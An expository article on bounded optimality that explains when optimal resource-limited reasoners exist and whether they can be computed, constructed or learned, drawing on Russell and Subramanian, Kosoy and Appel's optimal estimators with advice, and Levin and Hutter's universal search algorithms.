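# Existence of optimal bounded reasoners versus the ability to learn or find them

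## What it means for an optimal bounded reasoner to exist

A bounded reasoner is a program or circuit that must produce answers within a fixed limit on time, memory or size. Every program on a physical computer is one, including every trained neural network. An older ideal of rationality, the agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, leaves out the time needed to find that action. Many theorems use a more modest ideal and show that some reasoner does best among all those that respect a given limit. Such a reasoner is optimal relative to its class but may still do badly in absolute terms.

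A theorem that an optimal bounded reasoner exists can leave open whether anyone could obtain it. Some proofs include a practical way to build the reasoner, while others describe one that no procedure could output. This difference matters when arguing from the existence of an ideal bounded reasoner to the behaviour of an actual one.

### The best program a machine can hold

The economist Herbert Simon argued decades ago that theories of choice should take limited time and limited powers of deliberation into account, and the AI researcher Eric Horvitz used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987. In 1995 the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave the term a precise definition. They start from a machine M, a set of environments **E** with a probability for each, and a utility function that scores how events turn out. A program l takes in observations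 and returns actions while the environment carries on around it. Its value V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of the history that results when M runs l. The bounded-optimal program is then

l_opt = the program l, among all programs that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**).

A perfectly rational agent, by contrast, is the best of all functions from observations to actions. For most tasks, no program on M implements that function, because M cannot finish the calculation before the next observation arrives. A chess program that searches for the perfect move would eventually find it, but Russell and Subramanian note that it may take 10^50 times too long, so it would lose every game on time. Comparing programs instead of actions takes each program's thinking time into account and guarantees that at least one program meets the standard.

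An optimal program for M exists because M's finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, each program has a value, and a finite set of numbers has a largest member. For chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is 2^26 bits, Russell and Subramanian count 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Far fewer of these programs play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian do not identify such a program, and the proof does not show how it would play, or even whether it would play well.

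The argument fails for an infinite class, which can contain better and better programs but no best one. *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994) therefore defines the best performance of a class as an infimum, a level that its members get arbitrarily close to but need not reach.

### What "best" means for a forecaster

Many of the reasoners in this literature output probabilities. A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known, and the expected loss is the average penalty over the distribution of questions and outcomes. The optimal forecaster in a class is the one with the lowest expected loss.

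Two penalties are standard. Write p for the forecast probability of an event, and y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not. Squared loss, also known as the Brier score, is (p − y)². Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the theory behind both. Each is "strictly proper", meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, and only then. Suppose that the true probability of rain is 0.7:

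| Forecast | Expected squared loss | Expected log loss (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.300 | infinite |

Even the perfect forecast, 0.7, has a positive expected loss, because the rain is uncertain. Under squared loss, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which no forecaster can avoid, plus the square of the difference between the forecast and 0.7.

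A bounded class may not contain the true probability. If the only two programs that fit on the machine forecast 0.45 and 0.9, the table shows that 0.9 does better under squared loss and 0.45 does better under log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements about imperfect forecasters persist even with infinite data. So a claim that a bounded forecaster is optimal is incomplete unless it specifies the class, the loss, and the distribution of questions.

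### Four claims that sound alike

When someone writes that an optimal bounded reasoner exists, the sentence can stand for any of four claims, roughly in order of strength:

1. *Existence*: the class has a best member.
2. *Computability*: some procedure outputs a best member, given a description of the problem.
3. *Feasible construction*: some procedure does this in a reasonable time, which usually means a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
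4. *Learnability*: a feasible procedure finds a best or nearly best member from data alone, without a description of the process that generates the data.

If an optimal program exists for a single machine and a single task, it is trivially computable. The best chess program for a machine with 8 megabytes of memory is a finite string of bits, and for any such string there is a program that prints it. Computability becomes a substantive question only when one procedure must handle infinitely many problems, such as every memory size or every input length.

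An ordinary algorithm is *uniform*, meaning that one finite program handles inputs of every length. A Boolean circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so covering all lengths takes a *circuit family*, with a separate circuit for each length. Circuit families are *non-uniform*, meaning that there need not be any algorithm that produces the circuit for each length. *Non-Uniform Computation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, describes an equivalent setup in which a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an algorithm, receives an extra string called *advice* along with its input. The advice may depend only on the input's length. It can describe a circuit for the machine to simulate, and conversely, a circuit can have the advice wired into it. Polynomial-time machines with polynomial-length advice therefore solve exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits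 solve, a class known as P/poly.

Advice can contain information that no algorithm could produce. An example in lecture notes from Boston University uses inputs made up only of 1s, so there is one input of each length n. The question for length n is whether the n-th computer program eventually halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm answers this correctly for every n. But since each length has only one input, either a circuit that always outputs "yes" or one that always outputs "no" is correct for that length. An optimal bounded reasoner therefore exists at every length, with zero loss and the smallest possible circuit, but no algorithm can output the sequence of these circuits.

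The same gap appears for agents with no resource limit. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers agents that must handle every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero in each of these environments. For some ways of discounting future rewards, including the usual geometric one, such agents exist, but none is computable. For any computable agent with two possible actions, there is an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for the other action. Because the agent is computable, a computer could simulate this environment too. The agent never gets a reward there, though it could have earned the maximum. The paper also proves that if the shortfall itself must shrink to zero, and not just its average, then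 no agent, computable or not, qualifies under any computable discounting.

Even when the best program is computable, finding it may be infeasible. Given a computable way of scoring programs, one could in principle find the best chess program by scoring all 2^(2^26) of them. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, objects that bounded optimality only moves the burden of rationality from the agent to its designer, whose own problem is typically intractable. Das still regards bounded optimality as the right goal, and recommends that modellers settle for the best program known. The objection leaves the definition intact, but it means that the work of finding a program must be accounted for separately from the work of running it. Building a table of solved chess endgames, for instance, is a different task from consulting the table during play. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind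 to Grasp*, a framework for agents with a limited budget of work, accounts for the work of finding a program with "acquisition depth", which is roughly the least work needed to obtain a system with a required capability.

A program can be impractical to learn even when it is easy to write. Someone who has the key to a cipher can write the decoding program at once, while a learner who sees only examples may have no feasible way to find it.

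### A case where the best program is easy to find

Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal agents for a much simpler machine than a chess computer. Its programs are lists of rules. Each rule has a known run time and a known quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its recommendation. The machine runs the rules in order, and when a deadline arrives, it acts on the recommendation of the best rule that has finished. If the designer knows the deadline in advance, the best program is a single rule, the highest-quality one that finishes in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it can be better to run a quick, crude rule first so that the machine has a recommendation to act on if the deadline comes early.

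Their worked example has three rules: r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the program runs all three in order, r1 finishes at 2 seconds, r2 at 7 and r3 at 14. If the deadline falls before 2 seconds, the agent has nothing to act on and earns nothing. With probability 0.5 the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and the agent earns 0.2, and with probability 0.3 it falls after 7 seconds and the agent earns 0.5. The program's expected value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

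The third rule never finishes, so dropping it doesn't change the value, and Russell and Subramanian name r1 followed by r2 as an optimal program. Running r2 alone also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running r3 alone gives 0.21, as does r1 followed by r3, and r1 alone gives 0.16. The optimum is therefore 0.25, which several programs reach. With no deadline, the optimum on the same machine would be 0.7.

A designer can find an optimal list without comparing all 2^n lists that remain after sorting the n rules by quality. Appending a rule to a list increases the list's value by the improvement in quality multiplied by the probability that the deadline has not yet passed when the new rule finishes. In the example, r1 alone is worth 0.16, and appending r2 adds (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.09. The designer can use this formula to fill in a table of the best value for each last rule and each finishing time, which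 yields an optimal list in about n² × L steps, where L is the total run time of all the rules. L can be large, but for deadlines with a uniform or exponential distribution there are methods that need only about n² or n³ steps. For this class of programs, an optimal program therefore exists, is computable, and can feasibly be constructed.

Russell and Subramanian tried the method on a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the zip code on each letter before the next letter arrives at an unpredictable time. The rules were 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 units, and they assumed that accuracy rises with run time along a fixed curve. At the best operating speed, about six letters a minute, the optimal sequence of networks outperformed the best single network by about 7%, with no extra hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. These gains depend on the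 assumed accuracy curve, but the sequence is provably optimal given that curve.

### Learning the rules from data

All of this assumes that the designer already has the rules and knows how good they are. Russell and Subramanian relax the assumption using *agnostic learning*, which means finding a hypothesis nearly as good as the best in a class without assuming that any member of the class is correct. Kearns and colleagues define a class as agnostically learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every distribution of examples and every choice of tolerances ε and δ, returns with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose expected loss is within ε of the best in the class. The number of examples the algorithm draws must be polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. The class is *efficiently* learnable if the running time is polynomial too.

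Theorem 7 of *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* concerns an agent built from learned rules. Suppose that the learner finds, for each run time, a rule within ε of the best one, and estimates its quality to within ε_q. Then, with high probability,

V(l_opt) − V(l) ≤ ε + 2ε_q,

where l is the program that the designer assembles from the learned rules. The proof starts from the optimal program and swaps each of its rules for the learned rule with the same run time. The value of a program is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules, so the swap costs at most ε. The designer, however, sees only estimated qualities and picks the list that looks best. That list may be worth up to ε_q less than it seems, and the swapped program may be worth up to ε_q more than it seems, which accounts for the 2ε_q. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the learned agent falls short of the optimum by at most 0.04.

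The theorem assumes that the language of rules is agnostically learnable, and meeting that assumption is most of the difficulty. Kearns and colleagues give efficient agnostic learners for some classes, such as step functions of one variable under squared loss. But they also prove that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, it is infeasible to find even a near-best choice among some very simple logical rules. If a language is learnable only by trying every rule, the inequality still holds, but the procedure is useless in practice. The theorem also places the learner outside the agent, so the agent's limits on time and memory do not apply to the learning.

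### Optimality up to a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly different processor may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. A program l meets the average-case version if there is a constant k such that, for every rival program l′,

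V(l, kM, **E**) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**),

where kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times the memory. The worst-case version compares the programs on the least favourable environment of each level of complexity, and only above some minimum level. In both versions the constant applies to the machine and not to the time allowed, because a program that took k times longer on the same machine could simply miss its deadline.

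The same k has to work against every rival, but the definition doesn't limit how large it can be. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with such a program unless k were enormous. Similarly, universal search runs all programs in parallel and takes a constant multiple of the best one's time.

In one of their constructions the factor is small. A designer who does not know how the deadlines will be distributed can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, for 4, for 8 and so on. For any moment t, some program in this series has a deadline of at least t and less than 2t, and the series up to and including that program takes less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the series has therefore always done at least as well by time t as any single program on the original machine. With the three rules above, the series runs r1, r1 again and then r3.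 Its value is about 0.55 on the faster machine, compared with 0.25 for the optimal program on the slower one. The construction requires the best program for each fixed deadline. The designer can read these off a short list of rules, but for chess each of them is as hard to identify as the program that nobody could name.

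## Optimal estimators that depend on advice

Advice makes existence easy to prove, because the advice string can contain whatever the reasoner cannot work out. No algorithm can decide the set of lengths n for which the n-th computer program halts, but one bit of advice per length is enough to decide it, as in the earlier halting example. If the question about each string is whether its length belongs to the set, the same bit answers it for all 2^n strings of length n. This works for any set of lengths. There are uncountably many such sets and only countably many programs, so for nearly all of them no program could produce the advice bits.

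In that example, the advice is the answer. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy and Appel (2016) prove the less obvious result that, for any collection of questions, some efficient algorithm with a short advice string gives probability estimates that are, in the long run, about as accurate as those of any other efficient algorithm with the same kind of advice.

### Probabilities for questions with definite answers

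Kosoy and Appel start from a bet. A car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers you 10 to 1 that the number is composite. You can't factor it in your head. You do know that the share of primes among numbers of this size is about 1/ln(7614829), or roughly 0.06, and you can see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide this one. Each of those facts raises the probability, to 0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 22%. The bet breaks even at 1 in 11, so you should take it. (You would lose, since 7614829 = 271 × 28099.)

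The digits determine the answer, so classical probability theory gives only 0 or 1. The 22% reflects a shortage of computation. The example is informal, because a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime. Kosoy and Appel note that a strict version would need a tighter limit on computation.

Their formal setting has a function f that gives the correct answer to each question, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a probability distribution over questions for each size n. An estimator P is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and outputs a number for each question. P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

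E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε,

where ε is an error that must become small as the problem grows. The definition needs this allowance because a rival can always have a few answers written into its code, and so no estimator could win outright at every size. Kosoy and Appel chose squared loss partly because it also works when f is a quantity other than yes or no. The best estimate is then an expected value.

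### The proof that an optimal estimator exists

In Theorem 5.1, the estimator has a time budget t as well as a question size n. For each pair (n, t), the advice string is a program of at most log₂ t bits that has the lowest expected squared loss when run for t steps on the questions of size n. Such a program exists because there are only finitely many candidates. The estimator reads the advice, runs it as a program for t steps and outputs the result. For a budget of 1,024 steps, the advice has at most 10 bits and there are 2,047 candidate programs.

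This is Russell and Subramanian's counting argument for a best chess program, repeated for every size and budget. The theorem holds even if nobody carries out the comparison. The function f can be anything, including one that no algorithm computes. Kosoy and Appel call their construction "rather trivial".

The length limit matters because it determines when a rival joins the list. A rival whose program is 500 bits long joins only when the budget reaches 2^500 steps. The theorem also covers longer advice, such as t bits for a budget of t steps. The same rival then joins at 500 steps, but the list has about 2^501 entries by then. Longer advice also makes "optimal" a stronger claim, since the rivals get longer advice too.

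### An error allowance that forgives some budgets

The harder part of the proof concerns rivals that use more time than P. The definition lets a rival Q run for any polynomial number of steps, say t² when the budget is t, while P stops after t steps. P can therefore do worse than Q at budget t. But if Q's program is short enough, it is on P's list at budget t², so P with budget t² does at least as well as Q with budget t. The remaining step is to show that P does nearly as well with t steps as with t².

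This can fail, but only at a limited number of budgets. On yes/no questions, always answering 1/2 gives a loss of 0.25, so P's loss starts no higher than that, and it can't go below zero. If squaring the budget never raises P's loss, then along the budgets t, t², t⁴, t⁸ and so on, the loss can fall by more than 0.01 in at most 24 steps. At every other step, squaring the budget lowers P's loss by at most 0.01, so P with the budget before squaring is at most 0.01 worse than Q with that same budget.

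Kosoy and Appel use this observation to define which errors count as small. They multiply the error at each budget t by 1/(t log t), add up the results over all budgets, and require the total to stay below a constant times log log p(n), for some polynomial p. Under these weights, every range of budgets from a number to its square counts equally, so the range from a thousand steps to a million counts as much as the range from a million to a trillion. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the error has to be close to zero over most of them, though it may be large over a few.

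The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any particular budget. The permitted total also grows slowly with n, enough to allow complete failure at every budget up to 2^((log₂ n)²), which for 1,000-bit questions is about 2^99 steps. Kosoy and Appel show that their measure therefore counts a problem as fully solved even if it can be solved only in this kind of "quasi-polynomial" time. At every budget, P is still the best program of its own length and run time, and it fails only to match programs with more resources.

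A similar relaxation has since produced another existence theorem. The complexity-theoretic regularity lemma of 2009 concerns a function g that assigns a probability to each n-bit input. For every size s, there is a circuit, larger than s by a constant factor, that imitates g so well that no circuit of size s can reliably tell its random outcomes from g's. Several arguments had suggested that the imitating circuit must always be larger than the circuits that cannot tell it from g. Dwork and Tankala avoided this limit in *Supersimulators* (2025), whose results are now included in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), by letting s depend on g. For any yes/no function g, however complex, there is a size s at which some circuit of size s imitates g so well that no circuit of size up to s^100 can tell the two apart with an advantage of more than 0.1. As with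 Kosoy and Appel's budgets, such a size exists because accuracy can jump only a limited number of times as size increases. It lies between n and n^(10^300).

### A determined answer with an optimal estimate of 1/2

In one of Kosoy and Appel's examples, the optimal estimator is explicit and needs no advice. The example uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist. In this example, f also never sends two inputs to the same output. The estimator is given f(x) and y, where x and y are random strings of k bits each, and must estimate whether the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd. If x = 1011 and y = 0110, they share a 1 only in the third position, so the answer is yes.

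Since each f(x) comes from only one x, the estimator's input determines the answer. But a theorem of Goldreich and Levin shows that no efficient algorithm can guess this "hard-core bit" with a success rate noticeably above one half, so the constant 1/2, with a loss of 0.25, is an optimal estimator. If another efficient estimator had a loss of 0.24 at arbitrarily large k, its forecasts could be turned into guesses by answering yes with the forecast probability. These guesses would be wrong at most √0.24 of the time, or about 49%, and a success rate of 51% at arbitrarily large k would contradict the theorem.

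A reasoner with unlimited time would have zero loss on these questions, and so would whoever picked x. The optimal efficient estimator has the same loss as always answering 1/2, and it is optimal only because no other efficient estimator does better. If f is also hard for polynomial-size circuits, the constant 1/2 remains optimal even when compared with estimators that receive polynomially long advice. Pseudorandom functions extend this result from single bits to whole tables of answers.

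### In what sense the estimates are probabilities

Kosoy and Appel justify calling optimal estimates probabilities with a series of theorems showing that these estimates obey approximate versions of the usual laws of probability. They need to justify this because an algorithm can output 0.7 without assigning a probability of 0.7 to anything.

One of these is calibration. Suppose that P's estimates are close to 0.7 on a tenth of the questions, but the answer is yes for only half of those. A rival could copy P and subtract 0.2 on that group, which would lower the loss by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. So if no rival can improve on P by more than 0.001, P cannot be this badly calibrated. In general, when a group makes up a share α of the distribution, the average estimate in the group can be off by at most about √(ε/α). With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1 the limit is 0.1, and it is looser for rarer groups. The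 proof includes the size of the correction in the rival's advice, which is why the result assumes that enough advice is available. The argument applies to any group that an efficient algorithm can pick out, so the property is close to multicalibration.

The law for exclusive events requires a slightly stronger form of optimality, in which no efficient test given both the question and the estimate can predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. This means that the average of (P − f) × S must be close to zero for every efficient, bounded test S. An estimator with the lowest squared loss meets this condition if a very small amount of advice is available, although the error allowance grows from ε to √ε. If P₁ and P₂ are optimal in this sense for two events that cannot both happen, the error of P₁ + P₂ is the sum of their errors. No efficient test can predict that sum either, so P₁ +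 P₂ is an optimal estimator for whether one of the events happens. For example, if the estimates are 0.2 and 0.3, the optimal estimate of the probability that one of them happens is 0.5, up to this allowance.

Conditional probabilities work in a similar way. One can estimate A given B by dividing an optimal estimate for "A and B" by an optimal estimate for B. Kosoy and Appel prove that this gives an optimal estimator of A on the distribution restricted to questions where B holds, with the error allowance divided by the probability of B. If B holds for 1% of the questions, the allowance is a hundred times larger. They also find that when B is hard enough to rule out, two optimal estimators of A given B will nearly agree on average, even over questions where B is false. A question of the form "what if B?" then has a reasonably definite answer even though B is false.

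### Why there may be no optimal estimator without advice

Suppose again that the answer to a question depends only on its size, and that a uniform estimator P, one fixed program with no advice, is optimal among uniform estimators. By the definition of optimality, P must do nearly as well at every large size as two other uniform estimators, one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1. At each size one of these two is exactly right, so P's loss must be close to zero at every large size. P therefore effectively answers the question. If no efficient uniform algorithm can do that, then no optimal uniform estimator exists.

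Kosoy and Appel state the general principle in terms of constant advice. A rival with three bits of advice per size, for example, switches among a fixed, finite set of ordinary programs. An estimator that nearly matches each of these programs also nearly matches the rival, because the sum of the separate error allowances is still small. Any optimal uniform estimator therefore does nearly as well as rivals with constant advice, and one bit of such advice per size is enough to answer these questions perfectly.

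With the error allowance of Theorem 5.1, it is enough that no randomised algorithm can answer the questions in quasi-polynomial time, even if they are decidable. Kosoy and Appel use the same reasoning to argue that a uniform optimal estimator is unlikely for a problem that is "complete" for an average-case version of NP, meaning that the other problems in the class reduce to it. They leave open whether constant advice would be enough for that problem. A method related to universal search does give uniform optimal estimators for questions that an efficient process can generate together with unbiased estimates of their answers.

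The advice in the existence theorem is necessary for the undecidable set of lengths, because for every uniform estimator there is another estimator that does noticeably better at infinitely many sizes.

### How far two good estimators can disagree

Even where an optimal estimator exists, there may be several. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5.3 shows that any two estimators for the same problem that are optimal in the stronger sense have a mean squared difference within the error allowance. The idea behind it is simple enough to give in full, using an identity that Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, apply to trained models. Write L(P) for the expected squared loss of P, and let M = (P + Q)/2 be the average of two predictors. Expanding the squares gives

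E(P − Q)² = 2[L(P) + L(Q) − 2L(M)].

As a check, suppose that the true probability is 0.7, P outputs 0.6 and Q outputs 0.8. Each has a loss of 0.22, and their average, 0.7, has a loss of 0.21. The right-hand side is 2 × (0.44 − 0.42) = 0.04, which equals (0.8 − 0.6)².

Now let P be the best predictor in a class that is closed under averaging, so that M belongs to the class too. Then L(M) cannot be lower than L(P). If Q's loss is within ε of the optimum, the identity gives

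E(P − Q)² ≤ 2[L(P) + L(P) + ε − 2L(P)] = 2ε.

With ε = 0.01, the mean squared difference is at most 0.02, so the root-mean-square disagreement is at most about 0.14. Comparing P with mixtures that contain less and less of Q tightens the bound on the mean squared difference to ε, which lowers the bound on the root-mean-square disagreement to 0.1. The argument does not use the true probabilities, and both predictors may be poor, provided that no member of the class is much better.

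The bound holds only on average over the stated distribution. Two predictors with a mean squared difference of 0.02 could agree exactly on 98% of questions and give probabilities of 0 and 1 on the other 2%. On a group that makes up 1% of the distribution, the bound becomes 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is no restriction because the squared difference between two probabilities is never more than 1. Two optimal predictors can differ in any way on questions that the distribution never produces.

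Closure under averaging is also a real assumption. Polynomial-time estimators have it, since an algorithm can run two of them and average the results, and the total time is still polynomial. Neural networks of a fixed size do not, because computing the average of two networks with n internal units may take a network with 2n. For this case Eaton and colleagues prove that two networks of size n, each within ε of the best loss R_n for that size, satisfy

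E(P − Q)² ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + ε).

If doubling the networks' size would lower the best loss by 0.01, and each network is within 0.01 of the best loss for its size, their mean squared disagreement is at most 0.08, or about 0.28 in root-mean-square terms. The networks must nearly agree if both are well optimised and doubling their size would help little.

For losses between 0 and 1, the curve of best losses has to flatten somewhere. Doubling the network's size can lower the best loss by 0.01 or more at most 100 times, so a flat spot exists at some size up to 2^100. Eaton and colleagues expect flat spots to come much earlier in practice, because measured losses tend to follow a power law in which the benefit of doubling shrinks as n^(−γ), with γ typically between 0.05 and 0.5. Halving the benefit takes a network 4 times as large if γ = 0.5, but about a million times as large if γ = 0.05. A flat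 curve also does not mean that accuracy has reached its limit. In a related setting, where a learner combines many randomly drawn models, Eaton and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all the models are useless and a very rare one is perfect. Independent learners agree closely for a long time, but they are all badly wrong until they have drawn enough models to find the perfect one.

### Whether advice is a kind of training

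Kosoy and Appel concede that algorithms with advice "are not entirely realistic". They suggest reading them as algorithms that answer quickly after a slow computation done in advance. When the advice is short, a search for it can try every candidate. With a budget of about a million steps, the advice has 20 bits, and trying all two million candidates takes around two trillion steps per test question. The search also needs the correct answers to the test questions, which may take far longer to compute. For advice of polynomial length, trying every candidate is also slow, because the number of candidates is exponential.

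Training a neural network partly resembles precomputation. The developer does a large computation once, the resulting weights do not depend on the question a user asks later, and each answer then takes little computation. However, the advice in Theorem 5.1 is by definition the string with the lowest expected loss. Training may produce a different string, and the theorem does not establish how close that string comes to the best one.

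Another difference is that a learner's only advice is a set of labelled examples. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (2020) defines a complexity class, BPP/samp, for the problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve with such examples. Every problem in the class can also be solved with ordinary polynomial-length advice, because that advice can consist of a few good training sets and suitable random bits. *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023) uses a variant that permits some errors, and notes that no efficient classical learner can succeed if the functions to be learned lie outside this variant.

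Whether examples can replace advice depends on how the questions are chosen. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proves that examples are as powerful as advice if the questions can follow any distribution, but only because the choice of questions, rather than their labels, can then encode the advice. For any fixed sequence of distributions, examples are strictly weaker than advice, given a further complexity assumption. So a theorem that gives a reasoner arbitrary advice can give it more than any training set drawn from a fixed distribution could.

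The precomputation reading fails when the advice is uncomputable, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge. In the example of the undecidable lengths, a learner could get the bit for length n from a single correctly labelled string of that length. But someone has to supply the label, and no computation, however long, can supply it for every n.

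## Universal search and other optimal algorithms that can be written down

Unlike Kosoy and Appel's general construction, some optimal algorithms need no advice. They are ordinary programs that anyone could write down, and their optimality proofs are fairly short. Most of them are optimal because they run every possible competing program, which makes them far too slow to use.

### Levin's universal search

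In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. For instance, the factors of a large number may be hard to find, but a single multiplication confirms them. In general, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x, given x and a function g that is quick to compute.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how Levin's search runs all programs in parallel. A program l bits long gets a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth of the steps and a 10-bit program gets one step in 1,024. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Whenever a program outputs a candidate y, the search checks whether g(y) = x, and it stops at the first candidate that passes. The check is necessary because many short programs print wrong answers almost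 at once.

Suppose that some program of l bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check. By the time the whole search has taken 2^l × T steps, this program has had its T steps, so the search has either stopped already or stops now. The total cost is therefore at most 2^l × T. This holds for every program at once, including programs that nobody has thought of. For a program that needs one second, the bound works out as follows:

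| Length of the program | Slowdown factor 2^l | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.05 million | 12 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |
| 1 kilobyte (8,192 bits) | 10^2466 | 3 × 10^2458 years |

A kilobyte is perhaps twenty or thirty lines of code. But the factor doesn't depend on x, so complexity theorists treat it as a constant and ignore it.

The exact schedule hardly matters to the theory. A cruder version gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Hutter points out that this version is slower than a more careful schedule by at most a constant factor, because the careful schedule is itself a program on the list. For the same reason, it is at most a constant factor slower than any cleverer search method someone may invent.

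An algorithm can be optimal without anyone knowing how fast it is. The problem 3-SAT asks for values that make a logical formula true, where the formula is a list of clauses with three variables each. Many theorists had assumed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT for n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the complexity theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the new algorithm's run time as a polynomial times 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)). The algorithm decides whether a solution exists, and it can be used to find one by fixing the variables one at a time. Universal search had therefore been within a constant factor of this speed since 1973 on every formula that has a solution, but its proof of optimality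 did not show how fast that was. (On a formula without a solution, it runs forever.) If P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, then universal search already finds these solutions in polynomial time.

### Hutter's search through proofs

Many problems have no quick check. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm that a formula has no solution, for example. Hutter's algorithm handles any problem that comes with a correct program p\*, however slow, and it replaces the check on each answer with a proof about the program that produced it. Three processes run side by side:

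- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system. When it meets a proof that some program p gives the same output as p\* on every input, and never takes more than t_p(x) steps on input x, it puts p and t_p on a list.
- Process B gets another 10%. It calculates the time limits on the list for the actual input x, dividing its time among them as Levin's search does, and keeps track of the program with the lowest limit so far.
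- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs the current favourite for 1 step, then restarts with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever B has found a better one. The first program to finish supplies the answer.

Hutter proves that for every program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 t_p(x) + d_p × (time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Because of the restarts, C can take up to 4 times t_p(x) steps, and it gets only 80% of the time, so the total can reach 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x). The other terms contain the exponential search time. The factor d_p is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), where l(p) and l(t_p) are the lengths in bits of the program and of the formula for its time limit. The constant c_p is 40 × 2^(L + 1) times a quantity of order L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text,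 40 × 2^(L + 1) is about 9 × 10^302.

The algorithm needs a proof of equivalence because no finite number of trials can show that two programs agree on every input, and no algorithm can decide this in general. It needs the time limit so that C can run only one good program, whereas Levin's search divides its time among all of them and incurs the factor 2^l on every input. If a program is provably correct but has no convenient time limit, its own run time can serve as the limit. Calculating the limit then requires running the program, so the multiplier grows from 5 to 5 + d_p.

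Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes a constant multiple of n^2.81. Hutter's algorithm, starting from the school method, would match Strassen's to within a factor of 5 for large n, and would do the same for any faster method with a suitable proof, even one not yet discovered. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a method that takes about n^(2.25 + ε) steps for any ε > 0, with a formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean. If a suitable proof exists for a concrete program of this kind, Hutter's algorithm, which dates from 2002, was already nearly that fast on large enough matrices. Even if the proof were only 125 characters long, however, the matrices would need about 10^134 rows. Hutter remarks that his paper could be read as a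 warning against ignoring constants.

### Problems with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem limits what any such algorithm can achieve, because it shows that some problems have no fastest program, even if one ignores constant factors. For one such problem, any program can be replaced by another whose run time is at most the logarithm of the first one's on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on without end. No algorithm can generate this whole sequence of ever faster and longer programs.

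Hutter's theorem is consistent with Blum's because it compares the algorithm only with programs that have a proof of correctness. Blum's theorem applies to Hutter's algorithm too, so for such a problem some program is exponentially faster on almost all inputs. The formal system cannot prove that this program is correct, even though it is, because otherwise Hutter's algorithm would be within a constant factor of it on large inputs.

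Matrix multiplication may have a milder version of the same difficulty. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) notes that there could be algorithms taking n^2.1 steps, n^2.01, n^2.001 and so on, with no lowest exponent, but considers this unlikely. If each of them had a proof of the required kind, Hutter's algorithm would be faster than any given one of them on large enough inputs, because it would be within a factor of 5 of the next one in the sequence.

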